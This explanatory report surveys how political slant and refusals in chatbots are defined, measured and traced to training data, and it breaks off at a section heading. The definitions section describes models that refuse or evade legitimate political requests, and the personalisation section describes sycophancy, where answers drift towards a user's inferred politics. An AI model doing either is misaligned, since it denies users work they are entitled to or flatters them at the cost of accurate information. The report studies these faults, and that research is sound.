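# Political Slant and Refusals in Language Models: One Standard Model or Models Fitted to Each User

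## What political slant, refusal and personalisation mean

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce text of its own. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on these models. By February 2026, 49% of American adults used a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people. People ask chatbots about politics as well as recipes and homework. Some answers favour one political side, and some requests get no real answer. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about the causes of both and the remedy. One proposal is to give everybody the same carefully balanced model, and another is to fit the model to each user's outlook.

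### Four responses to one request

Suppose a woman preparing for a town debate asks a chatbot to help her write a speech arguing for stricter limits on immigration. A full answer would make the best honest case for her side, covering housing, wages for the lowest-paid workers, and how quickly a town can absorb newcomers. A one-sided answer would follow each of her points with a rebuttal and end with a paragraph on what immigrants contribute, although the same chatbot writes her opponent a confident speech without rebuttals. An evasion would summarise the history of immigration law and conclude that opinions differ. In a refusal, the chatbot would tell her that it cannot help with political persuasion.

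The full answer argues for only one side, but it isn't slanted, because she asked for one side. The slanted answer may look more balanced, but comparing it with her opponent's speech reveals the slant.

Political slant is a systematic tendency of a model's answers to favour one political side, relative to a stated reference point. A chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice, so a single one-sided answer may be an accident, and showing a slant takes a pattern over many requests. Anyone who alleges a slant also has to state the reference point, because the political centre differs between countries. An answer that treats tax-funded health care for all as the sensible default is well to the left in the United States but near the middle in Britain.

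OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) divides political bias into five behaviours that a grader can look for. The model may dismiss the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's phrasing in scare quotes. It may amplify the question's charged language, or present a political opinion as its own. It may cover only one legitimate perspective when the user didn't ask for a single side, or decline a political question without a valid reason. OpenAI is grading its own products, and what counts as a valid reason depends on its own rulebook, the Model Spec. But the list usefully counts an unjustified refusal as bias, since a chatbot that wrote the opponent's speech and refused to write the woman's would favour the opponent, just as it would if it wrote hers badly.

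None of the five behaviours requires a false statement. OpenAI notes that one-sided framing or selective evidence can slant an answer "even when individual facts are correct". A speech can be accurate in every line while citing only the studies that find immigration lowers wages, or only those that find no such effect. Factual errors are a separate fault. The Washington Post found chatbots inventing electoral races and misidentifying candidates in October 2026, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post from a research group at Princeton University. Fact-checking catches such errors but can leave a slant in place. The two faults overlap when the errors consistently favour the same side. When the evidence supports one party's claim, an accurate answer has no slant relative to the evidence but does have one relative to the midpoint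 between the parties.

A refusal declines a request, fully or in part. An evasion seems to answer but does not do what the user asked. Evasion is harder to notice, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere, while one who gets four paragraphs of legal history may assume that was the best answer available. Some refusals are not political, such as when a chatbot cannot name the winner of yesterday's vote. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) uses a taxonomy that separates refusals because the model *should not* comply (the law, privacy, dangerous information, a developer's instruction) from refusals because it *cannot* (a missing tool, a missing skill, information too recent for its training).

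El Touny came to the subject after asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a magazine article and a think-tank report on Israel's use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot declined, citing blocked content, both then and when El Touny repeated the request some time later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, summarised the material without warning messages. One user's trial cannot show how common such blocks are, but it does show that a sensitive topic does not by itself determine whether a chatbot refuses, since the four companies had evidently set different limits.

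### How developers make a chatbot, and where slant and refusal enter

Developers begin with pretraining. They gather vast amounts of text (web pages, books, forums, computer code), split it into word fragments called tokens, and train a network to predict each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, whether that is a speech for tighter borders or a rebuttal to one. Slant can already enter through the mix of sources. If most of the polished writing about immigration in the collection leans one way, the most probable continuation will too. Developers also filter the collection, and the model will later reproduce poorly any viewpoint they remove. Refusal is rare at this stage because a base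 model has not yet learned to treat text as a request.

Fine-tuning on example answers teaches it to do that. According to El Touny, developers show the model prompts paired with ideal responses written by people or other models. Somebody therefore has to decide what the ideal response to the woman's request is. The model learns to write a forceful speech if the examples include one, and to refuse if they include polite refusals of anything that resembles propaganda. It may then also refuse requests that only look similar.

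Preference training comes next. Raters, who may be people or other models, see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving every response a score. In the standard version the scores *r* relate to the choices like this:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, raters are equally likely to pick either response. If A leads by one point, raters would pick it about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher. Some skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly. The formula treats a preference for clear writing and a preference for a political view in the same way. If raters choose the hedged speech over the plain one in 73% of comparisons, the hedged speech scores about one point higher,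 and training pushes the chatbot towards hedging. Refusals can also score higher if the guidelines tell raters to reward caution on divisive subjects.

The public uses this trained model with several other parts added around it. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the developer, which the model reads before the user's message. An instruction there to avoid elections can produce refusals whatever the training encouraged. Filters are separate programs that check the request or the response and can block either. Search tools bring in web pages, and the choice of pages can slant an answer. Memory carries information from a user's past conversations into new ones. Copilot's refusal probably came from one of these added parts, because Microsoft has built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's own chatbot summarised the same article.

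Researchers often test a model through its API, a programming interface that lets them send thousands of questions by code. The Algorithms+Elections Project objects that the commercial product can behave quite differently because it adds system-level instructions, tools and personalisation. A slant found through the API may therefore be weaker or stronger in the product.

### The same answer for everyone, or an answer for each user

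A standard model is one model with the same default behaviour for every user. It still follows instructions, so anyone who asks for the speech arguing for stricter limits can have it. It gives the same kind of answer to the same request, whoever sends it. OpenAI states a similar aim for ChatGPT, which should be objective by default, "with the user in control". It may mirror a user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should not change with the political slant of the question.

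A user-tuned model adapts its answers to one user, through instructions, memory or further training. It matters a great deal who does the adapting. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. Johnson did the adapting himself, so he knew what the chatbot had been told and could have told it something else. He recalled that it had once refused to answer a political question. This time it said that it should not tell him how to vote, but offered to examine the candidates by criteria he chose. Johnson told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and that he is on the left on immigration.

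A model can also fit its answers to a user by inference. According to the Algorithms+Elections Project, ChatGPT's memory uses previous conversations, including details the user never asked it to keep, to shape later answers. A remark about a workplace, made while drafting a letter, may affect an answer about whom to vote for. Even with memory switched off, the model often has access to the user's full name, rough location and data about past usage. The user has stated no political preference and may not know that a neighbour would have received a different answer.

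In practice the two kinds of fitting overlap. What Johnson typed in September to help him choose a senator could affect an answer about tariffs in December, when he may have forgotten typing it. The Project's audit, run just before the midterms, found that answers moved slightly towards the user's party when memory was on. Sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what the user seems to believe without being asked to, makes the two kinds even harder to separate. A hint in the question can be enough to cause it, without any memory. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a voter could "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

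Users can be harmed by fitting they choose, such as a chatbot that only agrees with them, and can benefit from fitting that is inferred, such as a chatbot correctly working out their congressional district. Consent matters, but so does whether the fitting changes the examples and reading level or the evidence and conclusion. The underlying dispute is whether neutrality means answering everyone alike or mirroring each person's outlook.

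### How many people ask chatbots about politics

The Algorithms+Elections Project put the share of US adults who have used AI for election information at between 8% and 40%, "depending on how you ask". The low figure, roughly 20 million people, comes from a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). The high figure comes from a report by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

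Pew asked only whether people were currently using chatbots to follow the midterms. Verasight asked a broader question in *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults. About 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves about 44% who do so at least occasionally. A figure of 40% therefore need not conflict with Pew's 8%, because many more people have at some time asked a chatbot something political than were using one to follow the midterms.

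The cut-off for frequency also matters. In Pew's August 2026 results, reported in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), 3% of adults get news from chatbots often, 12% sometimes, 20% rarely and 65% never. The share who get news this way is 15% if it covers only "often" and "sometimes", and 35% if it also includes "rarely". The choice of pollster makes less difference. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) found 4%, 15%, 20% and 61% with much the same question in July.

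Yet in February, when Pew asked a yes-or-no question about whether people ever use chatbots to get news, only 13% of adults said they did. Growth cannot explain the gap between 13% and 35%, since the four-option version had already produced 25% in 2025. The question format is a likelier explanation. In February, Pew asked the news question only of people who had first said they use chatbots, and "rarely" is an easy choice for someone who would otherwise have answered no.

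Some figures also describe a smaller group than readers may assume. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, reports that this 8% of adults is 15% of chatbot users. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) also gives a figure of 15%, but this is the share of registered voters who told the polling firm Change Research in May that they were likely to consult a chatbot about candidates, so it measures expected rather than actual use.

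For slant and refusal, what people ask matters at least as much as how many ask. Among Pew's 8%, according to the Fingerlakes1.com summary, 76% looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had seen or heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate. That last group is about 3% of all adults. For now, most people (63%, according to Verasight) say they would not be comfortable using a chatbot to help decide their vote.

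A small but growing share of adults regularly get civic information from chatbots. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults in July and August, 11% got information about the government from a chatbot every day, up from 6% in 2024, and another 11% did so at least weekly. Only 7% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in that information. To check a piece of midterm news, 4% go first to a chatbot and 37% to an internet search. But search results now often open with a summary written by a language model, and 60% of adults told Pew Research Center that they read those summaries. Surveys about chatbots therefore miss some people who read a model's answer when they check a claim by searching.

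## How political slant is measured and what the tests find

One user sees too few of a chatbot's political answers to tell whether they lean left or right, but researchers can collect thousands. They have measured slant with fixed questionnaires, ratings by ordinary users, matched requests from opposite political sides, and large sets of realistic writing tasks. Because these methods define the political middle differently, the same chatbot can score as left-wing on one test and balanced on another.

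### Fixed questionnaires

Most early studies treated the model as a survey respondent. They often used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz from 2001 with 62 propositions on subjects from multinational companies to astrology. The respondent rates each one on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A formula turns the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one running from the economic left to the economic right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Large chatbots have mostly scored on the libertarian left.

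Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, examined how much of that result comes from the way researchers put the questions. They took four models from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family and gave each of them the quiz in 300 set-ups. The set-ups varied the language (there were 14), the wording of the instructions, the order of the options, the letters or numbers that labelled them, and several other details. The team did not let the model write a reply. They read off the probability it assigned to each option and computed an expected score:

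score = Σ_q Σ_k p_q(k) · w_q(k)

Here p_q(k) is the model's probability of choosing option k on proposition q, and w_q(k) is the number of points the quiz awards for that choice. The quiz's scoring is secret, so the team submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and inferred the points from the resulting scores. They found that 18 propositions determine the economic score, 43 determine the social score, and one affects neither.

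Most of the models again leaned libertarian left on average. But changing only the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, which is large compared with the economic score of −2.73 for Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized model. Some instructions had larger effects. When the team told models in a chat version of the quiz to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", social scores moved 0.6 to 3.1 points towards the authoritarian end. When the Qwen models reasoned at length before answering, their economic scores moved about 0.3 points further left. A researcher who gives the quiz once, in English, with a single wording, may correctly identify which way a large model leans but badly misjudge how far.

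A score near the centre is even harder to interpret. A model that always picked the first option, whatever the proposition, would score 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social one, and would look rather authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues cancel this effect by averaging over reversed orders of the options and labels. After that correction, a model that answers at random lands exactly in the middle. The smallest Gemma model did this, so its central score is not evidence of centrist views. Only 50% of its answers pointed towards the libertarian left, the rate expected by chance, compared with about 70% for the largest Gemma model.

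The team also told models to answer as centrists. The largest Gemma model then gave milder economic answers, but most still leaned left. The share that were "strongly" one way or the other fell from 61% to 21%, while the share pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%.

Even a stable score would be relative to a 2001 quiz whose zero point is not the average opinion of any public. National questionnaires partly solve this problem. The test reported in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) used statements from quizzes that match Danish voters with candidates, so the statements at least came from Danish politics. But voters rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "disagree", and a model that chooses "agree" may still write a balanced essay on the same statement.

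### Ratings by users

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University measured slant by asking Americans to rate models' answers to political questions. They put 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies, on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the respondents compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them. The 10,007 respondents made 180,126 judgements, or 18 each.

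Respondents perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw a smaller one in the models of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, while those of Elon Musk's xAI had the second-largest perceived left slant, after OpenAI's. *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) reports a later round with models released by late summer 2025. In that round, xAI's Grok was perceived as the most left-leaning, and Google's Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left slant.

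The strongest part of this evidence is that Republicans and Democrats both saw a left slant. If only Republicans had seen one, it might have reflected their own distance from the centre, but Democrats had no such reason to see it.

The researchers also tested a short instruction asking the model to take a neutral stance. Respondents then saw less slant and rated the answers as better, and Republicans in particular noticed the change. On the death penalty, for example, a model from Alibaba had called for abolition, arguing that everybody deserves a second chance, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A Google model's neutral answer gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

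Neutral answers also contained more words like "balance", "careful" and "complex". Since Gemma became milder without changing direction much, the instruction may have changed only the tone of some answers. Google's answer included both sides' arguments, so it improved in substance as well as tone. For other answers, a rating of perceived slant cannot distinguish a change in substance from a change in tone.

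Hall acknowledges a more basic limit of user ratings, which is that people may find a false answer neutral or a true one partisan. The study mostly avoided this problem by choosing questions on which people can agree about the facts and still disagree. On vaccines or election results, the same method could penalise a model for being right. The ratings also come from Americans, so they reflect where American respondents feel the middle is. Surveys on this scale are too expensive for companies to run whenever they change a model, and Hall told Harrison that AI models cannot yet predict the public's perceptions accurately enough to replace them.

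### Matched requests from opposite sides

Testers can measure slant without defining a political centre by sending the model two requests that differ only in political direction and comparing the responses. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a version of this test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, in which another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the responses.

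In the town debate on immigration, for example, one request is for a persuasive speech supporting stricter limits and the other is for one opposing them. The grader first scores whether both requests got help of equal quality (even-handedness). For persuasive writing, Anthropic's grading instructions define quality by evidence, such as statistics, examples and expert testimony, and by persuasive presentation. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. The grader then scores whether a response acknowledges the other side with caveats or counterarguments (opposing perspectives). Last, it checks whether the model declined either request.

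If the model rebuts every point within the speech for stricter limits but writes the opposing speech without rebuttals, the pair scores poorly on even-handedness. One of the two responses counts as including opposing perspectives, and neither counts as a refusal. If the model puts rebuttals in both speeches, the pair can score well on even-handedness, and both responses count as including opposing perspectives, although neither speaker got the speech they wanted. A high score for opposing perspectives is therefore desirable when someone asks a question, but it may be a drawback when they want an advocate.

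In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest on opposing perspectives, at 46%. Refusals were rare, at 9% or less. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the figures show how much models' scores differ under this method.

The comparison between companies was not quite fair. Anthropic tested its own models with their system prompt, which tells Claude to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic concedes that system prompts can make a noticeable difference. GPT-5 scored five or six points below the Claude models, and the lack of a system prompt may explain part of that gap, although Gemini came first without one.

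The grader is a larger worry. Hall objects that companies should not grade their own models, since a model may miss a slant that it shares. Anthropic answers that the choice of grader matters little. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. But two graders can agree because both miss the same slant. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they correctly identified 19% of far-left content but only 2% of far-right content. Labelling articles differs from comparing two speeches, but these errors are reason enough to check a model's political judgements against people's.

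In a check on 250 prompts, Anthropic also found that the graders disagreed most about the responses of Llama 4, the lowest scorer. GPT-5 missed some evasions, sometimes passing a pair in which one response was polite and neutral but never did what the user wanted. Claude marked such pairs as failures.

OpenAI's test, published a month before Anthropic's, varies both the political slant of a question and how emotionally charged it is. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, charged liberal and charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question describes an invasion and asks why the military is not making the border safer.

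GPT-5 grades each answer on five axes, one for each behaviour described earlier. An answer to the charged conservative question loses points for user invalidation if it puts "invaded" in scare quotes, and for user escalation if it repeats that the country is losing control. Saying "I think we should send troops" counts as personal political expression, covering only the humanitarian case against troops counts as asymmetric coverage, and declining to discuss the matter counts as a political refusal. The axes are separate because an answer can flatter a conservative and still leave out half of the evidence, and a single left–right score would combine those faults.

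The combined score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. In October 2025 the older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. The company's models were nearly objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderately biased on charged ones. Strongly worded liberal questions reduced their objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

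OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses concern cooking, code or homework. If one response in fifty were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 0.5% of the political ones, which is still low but fifty times higher.

Tests that use matched requests also have a reference point, because whoever writes the test decides which two positions deserve equal treatment. Both companies drew mainly on American controversies, and Anthropic weighted every topic equally, regardless of how much the public cared about it. Equal help for both sides is a sensible standard for a debate speech but a poor one for a factual question where nearly all the evidence favours one answer.

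### The Washington Post's test and the 30-word limit

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions and counted how often an answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, did so in 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

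These slants are much larger than the companies' own tests suggest, partly because of the Post's instructions. The Post told the models to write at a ninth-grade level and use no more than 30 words, which is barely enough for one argument, let alone a counterargument. A critic who reran the test found that GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell from about 80% to 62% without the word limit, and to 34% without any of the Post's style instructions. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 38% to 17% and then to 9%.

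The critic then dropped questions on which one of the two positions had little support even in its own party, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. GPT-5.5's share fell again, to 16%, and Claude's to zero. Unlike lifting the word limit, which changes how the model may answer, removing questions changes which disagreements count as left against right. The Post's scoring rewarded models for saying something in favour of conquest, and only Gemini did.

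Some slant remained. An answer can mention both sides and still favor one. When the critic had other models grade which side the same answers favored, they rated 73% of GPT-5.5's answers as at least somewhat left-leaning, compared with 30% of Claude's.

The word limit is also defensible. People read short answers at the top of search results and hear them from voice assistants, and a limit that leaves room for only one argument shows which one the model puts first. The Post's figures are best read as describing very short answers to blunt questions, and they are a poor guide to what GPT-5.5 writes when it has a page to answer.

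### Realistic writing tasks

Many people ask chatbots to write something without ever asking for the chatbot's opinion. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) tests for slant in responses to such requests. It combines 3,916 templates derived from real conversations, such as "write a letter to my boss about X", with 212 political issues to make about 2.5 million prompts. A second model labels each response as only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral, mostly against, only against, or a refusal. If a model favours the same side of an issue across letters, speeches and story outlines, the slant is unlikely to result from the wording of one prompt.

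The method depends on the model that does the labelling. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) compared labels from six candidate models with those trained people had given to the same 500 responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an accuracy score (macro F1) of 0.81 out of 1. Such labels are good enough to compare thousands of texts, though many individual labels will be wrong. They also record only which side a text takes, so a text that calls a policy "tough" and one that calls it "cruel" can receive the same label.

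Lim and Röttger used the method to compare two American models with two Chinese ones. They drew 60 issues from news coverage, half about the United States and half about China, and sent each model 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese. The table combines the responses that were mostly or only against each issue.

| Model | US issues, English prompts | US issues, Chinese prompts | China issues, English prompts | China issues, Chinese prompts |
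|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 10.5% | 8.1% | 33.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | 17.8% | 16.3% | 39.7% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 19.2% | 30.2% | 34.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 19.0% | 30.4% | 27.1% | 10.8% |

All four models wrote less critically on Chinese issues when the prompt was in Chinese. On Xi Jinping's approach to governance, GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly neutral texts in English and mostly supportive ones in Chinese. On American issues, only the two Chinese models became more critical in Chinese. Overall, the prompt's language mattered slightly more than the developer's country.

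These four models are now old, and Lim and Röttger cannot say whether the differences between American and Chinese models come from the training text or from later decisions by the developers. But the comparison raises a problem for stating a model's slant as a single number. GPT-4o-mini's answers lean more towards China in Chinese than in English, and nothing in the data shows that either language is the neutral one.

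### The same models in Swedish politics

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of test before the Swedish election of September 2026. The researchers, led by Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, took 97 issues from popular Swedish voting quizzes, which also record the positions of the eight parties in parliament, and added ten of their own. They combined the 107 issues with 77 writing tasks and three framings (neutral, for and against) and sent the prompts to six models, making 148,302 requests in total.

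Their calculation is easiest to follow on one issue, the proposal for a third legal gender. Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts that were only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, and it refused 3 times. With 2 points for each text entirely in favour, −2 for each text entirely against, and refusals left out, its score is

(2×11 + 1×1 + 0×25 − 1×17 − 2×20) / 74 = −0.46

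The other five models averaged +0.83. On the same scale, the Left Party, the Greens and the Centre Party stood at +2, which was 2.46 from Grok, while the Liberals stood at −1, which was 0.54 away. The Social Democrats, Sweden's main centre-left party, stood at −2, as did three parties on the right. Averaging these distances over the 97 issues shows how close a model is to each party.

The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, at average distances between 1.45 and 1.52. The Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party, were almost as close to Grok. But the differences between parties were small, and none was statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says that the results show no support for any party and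 that the models tend to land near the centre of Swedish politics.

The Social Democrats' closeness may partly reflect how emphatically the parties answered the quizzes. Parties can only score −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a model that wrote only neutral texts would still be between 1 and 2 points from every party. It would be closest to the party that gave mild answers most often.

The prompts also seem to have made the models more likely to agree with the proposals. The paper's example of a neutral prompt, translated into English, is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites a case in favour. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any neutrally framed issue. The five models other than Grok scored well above zero both on introducing a third legal gender and on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although the two proposals are politically opposed. The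 team has not yet finished checking the automatic labels against human ones.

Comparisons between models are safer, because all six received the same prompts. Grok opposed the third legal gender and supported the repeal more strongly than the others, so it was consistently more conservative than they were, not just more willing to agree. It was also more supportive of making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22 against an average of −0.03). OpenAI's model wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 issues, whereas 80% of GPT-5.5's answers in the Post's test were left-only. The two tests asked different questions, and the Swedish texts could run to several hundred words.

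Bruinsma and colleagues note that similar writing tasks in the United States had put all the tested models nearer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that the political context explains the contrast, since Sweden has higher taxes and a larger welfare state and is generally to the left of America. For example, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty in the Post's test, which put them to the left of most Americans, who have favoured it for decades. In Sweden, as in the rest of the European Union, abolition is settled law.

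Grok 4.3 was the most right-leaning of the major models in both the Post's test and the Swedish one, but its position relative to the public differed between the two countries. In the Post's test it gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones, while in the Swedish test it was as close to the Moderates as to the Social Democrats.

A left–right scale can miss a slant toward one party. Miyazaki and Hall asked five models for voting advice for 36,300 invented voters during Japan's 2026 lower-house election. When the voters stated no policy views, the models showed no uniform left-wing bias. When the voters held left-leaning views, all five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties had similar positions on the same issues. On a left–right scale, that advice would count as a good match for the voters, even though it would disadvantage the other left-wing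 parties.

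## How training data and human ratings produce a slant

Tests of finished models show that many of them lean left on American political questions, but not whether the lean starts in pretraining, fine-tuning or preference training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their training text, so the direct evidence comes from smaller models whose developers publish theirs.

### The political content of training text

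In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training text of three such models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which they chose because the collections do not overlap. Falcon 2 was trained on a web collection called RefinedWeb, and Pythia on one called the Pile. OLMo 3's developers released the text used in several stages of training: Dolma 3 for most of pretraining, the more strictly filtered Dolmino 3 for the last tenth of pretraining, example answers for fine-tuning, and paired answers for preference training.

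Dolma 3 alone is about four terabytes, so the team drew random samples, aiming for 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from most of the other datasets. They used the entire preference set. They excluded code, mathematics and anything not in English. Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document left, right or neutral based on its vocabulary ("death tax" or "estate tax"), the policies it supported and what it omitted. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the team used the other model's label. If one labelled it left and the other right, they used Gemma's label.

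| Text | Used for | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Paired answers | OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

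Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. Most of the text was neutral, and the neutral documents examined mostly contained things like conversation, cancer studies and football seasons. The two sides also wrote about partly different subjects. Typical left-leaning documents discussed minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while typical right-leaning ones discussed taxation, net neutrality, Christianity and gun laws. A model trained on this text therefore gets more left-leaning writing overall, but still gets plenty of conservative writing about tax.

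The datasets used after pretraining contain about half as much political content as the pretraining data, but that content is much more lopsided. Safety training may be part of the reason. One common topic in OLMo 3's example answers has "stereotypes", "inclusive", "discrimination", "harmful" and "respect" among its most typical words, which are words a chatbot uses when it declines to generalise about a group of people. A classifier could easily label such an answer left-leaning even if its writer had no party in mind.

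To check the ratios in the table, the team tested the classifier on 2,923 news articles that people had already rated. It found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so on this evidence the true ratios could be higher than the table shows. Mislabeled neutral documents are a bigger problem. The classifier gave a political label to 14% of the neutral articles, which made up only two fifths of the test. About 95% of the pretraining text is neutral, so even a much lower error rate on ordinary web pages could account for a good part of the documents counted as political. A second check used documents from Dolma itself, but it included no neutral ones and so could not measure this error.

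Ceron and colleagues also counted documents by news outlet. Among documents from American outlets with a known lean, between 80% and 86% came from left-leaning outlets, meaning those closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. This matches the direction of the table. But 74 of the 94 outlets on the list (79%) count as left-leaning, so the result mostly reflects that America's most visited news sites lean left by the annotators' standard.

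### What a correlation of 0.88 can support

To compare the text with the models' behaviour, the team needed both on the same scale. They took 239 statements from voting quizzes in seven European countries and sorted them into eight policy issues, such as a larger welfare state or a restrictive migration policy. Each statement went to each model in 72 versions, 30 times per version, and the answers gave the model a stance between −1 (always against the policy) and +1 (always in favour). For the training text, another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, labelled which documents supported or opposed each policy, and the stance was

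stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

In RefinedWeb, for example, 234 documents supported a restrictive migration policy and 280 opposed it, a stance of −0.09. For environmental protection, 839 documents were in favor and 217 against, a stance of +0.59.

The team then calculated the correlation between the eight stances in the text and those of the model trained on it. A correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means no linear relationship. The average over seven comparisons was 0.88. Five of the seven involved versions of OLMo 3, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.96. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia. Pythia gave many unusable answers, and its confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.93, so its result is compatible with no relationship.

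The correlations mainly confirm that the training text and the models both lean left. They provide little evidence that models pick up their politics from the text issue by issue, partly because each correlation rests on only eight points. In addition, supporting the policy is the left-wing position on four of the issues and the right-wing position on the other four. Anything that leans left will therefore score positive on the first four and negative on the rest, and any two things that lean left will correlate strongly. Based on the published document counts, a hypothetical model that took the left-wing side with equal strength on all eight issues would correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.91, slightly higher than the real Falcon 2 does.

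The result also doesn't link a model to its own training text in particular. Choosing models trained on separate collections was sensible, but the stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. Falcon 2's correlation with the Pile, which it never trained on, must therefore be between 0.84 and 0.91. Its correlation with almost any other large collection of English web pages would be similar.

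Ceron and colleagues say that their result is an association and does not show that changing the training text would change the model. Training the same model twice, on text with different political mixes, would test this, but nobody has yet done so at scale. For now, their most useful finding is that OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as its later versions on every issue, so fine-tuning and preference training cannot fully explain the slant.

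### Did base models once lean right?

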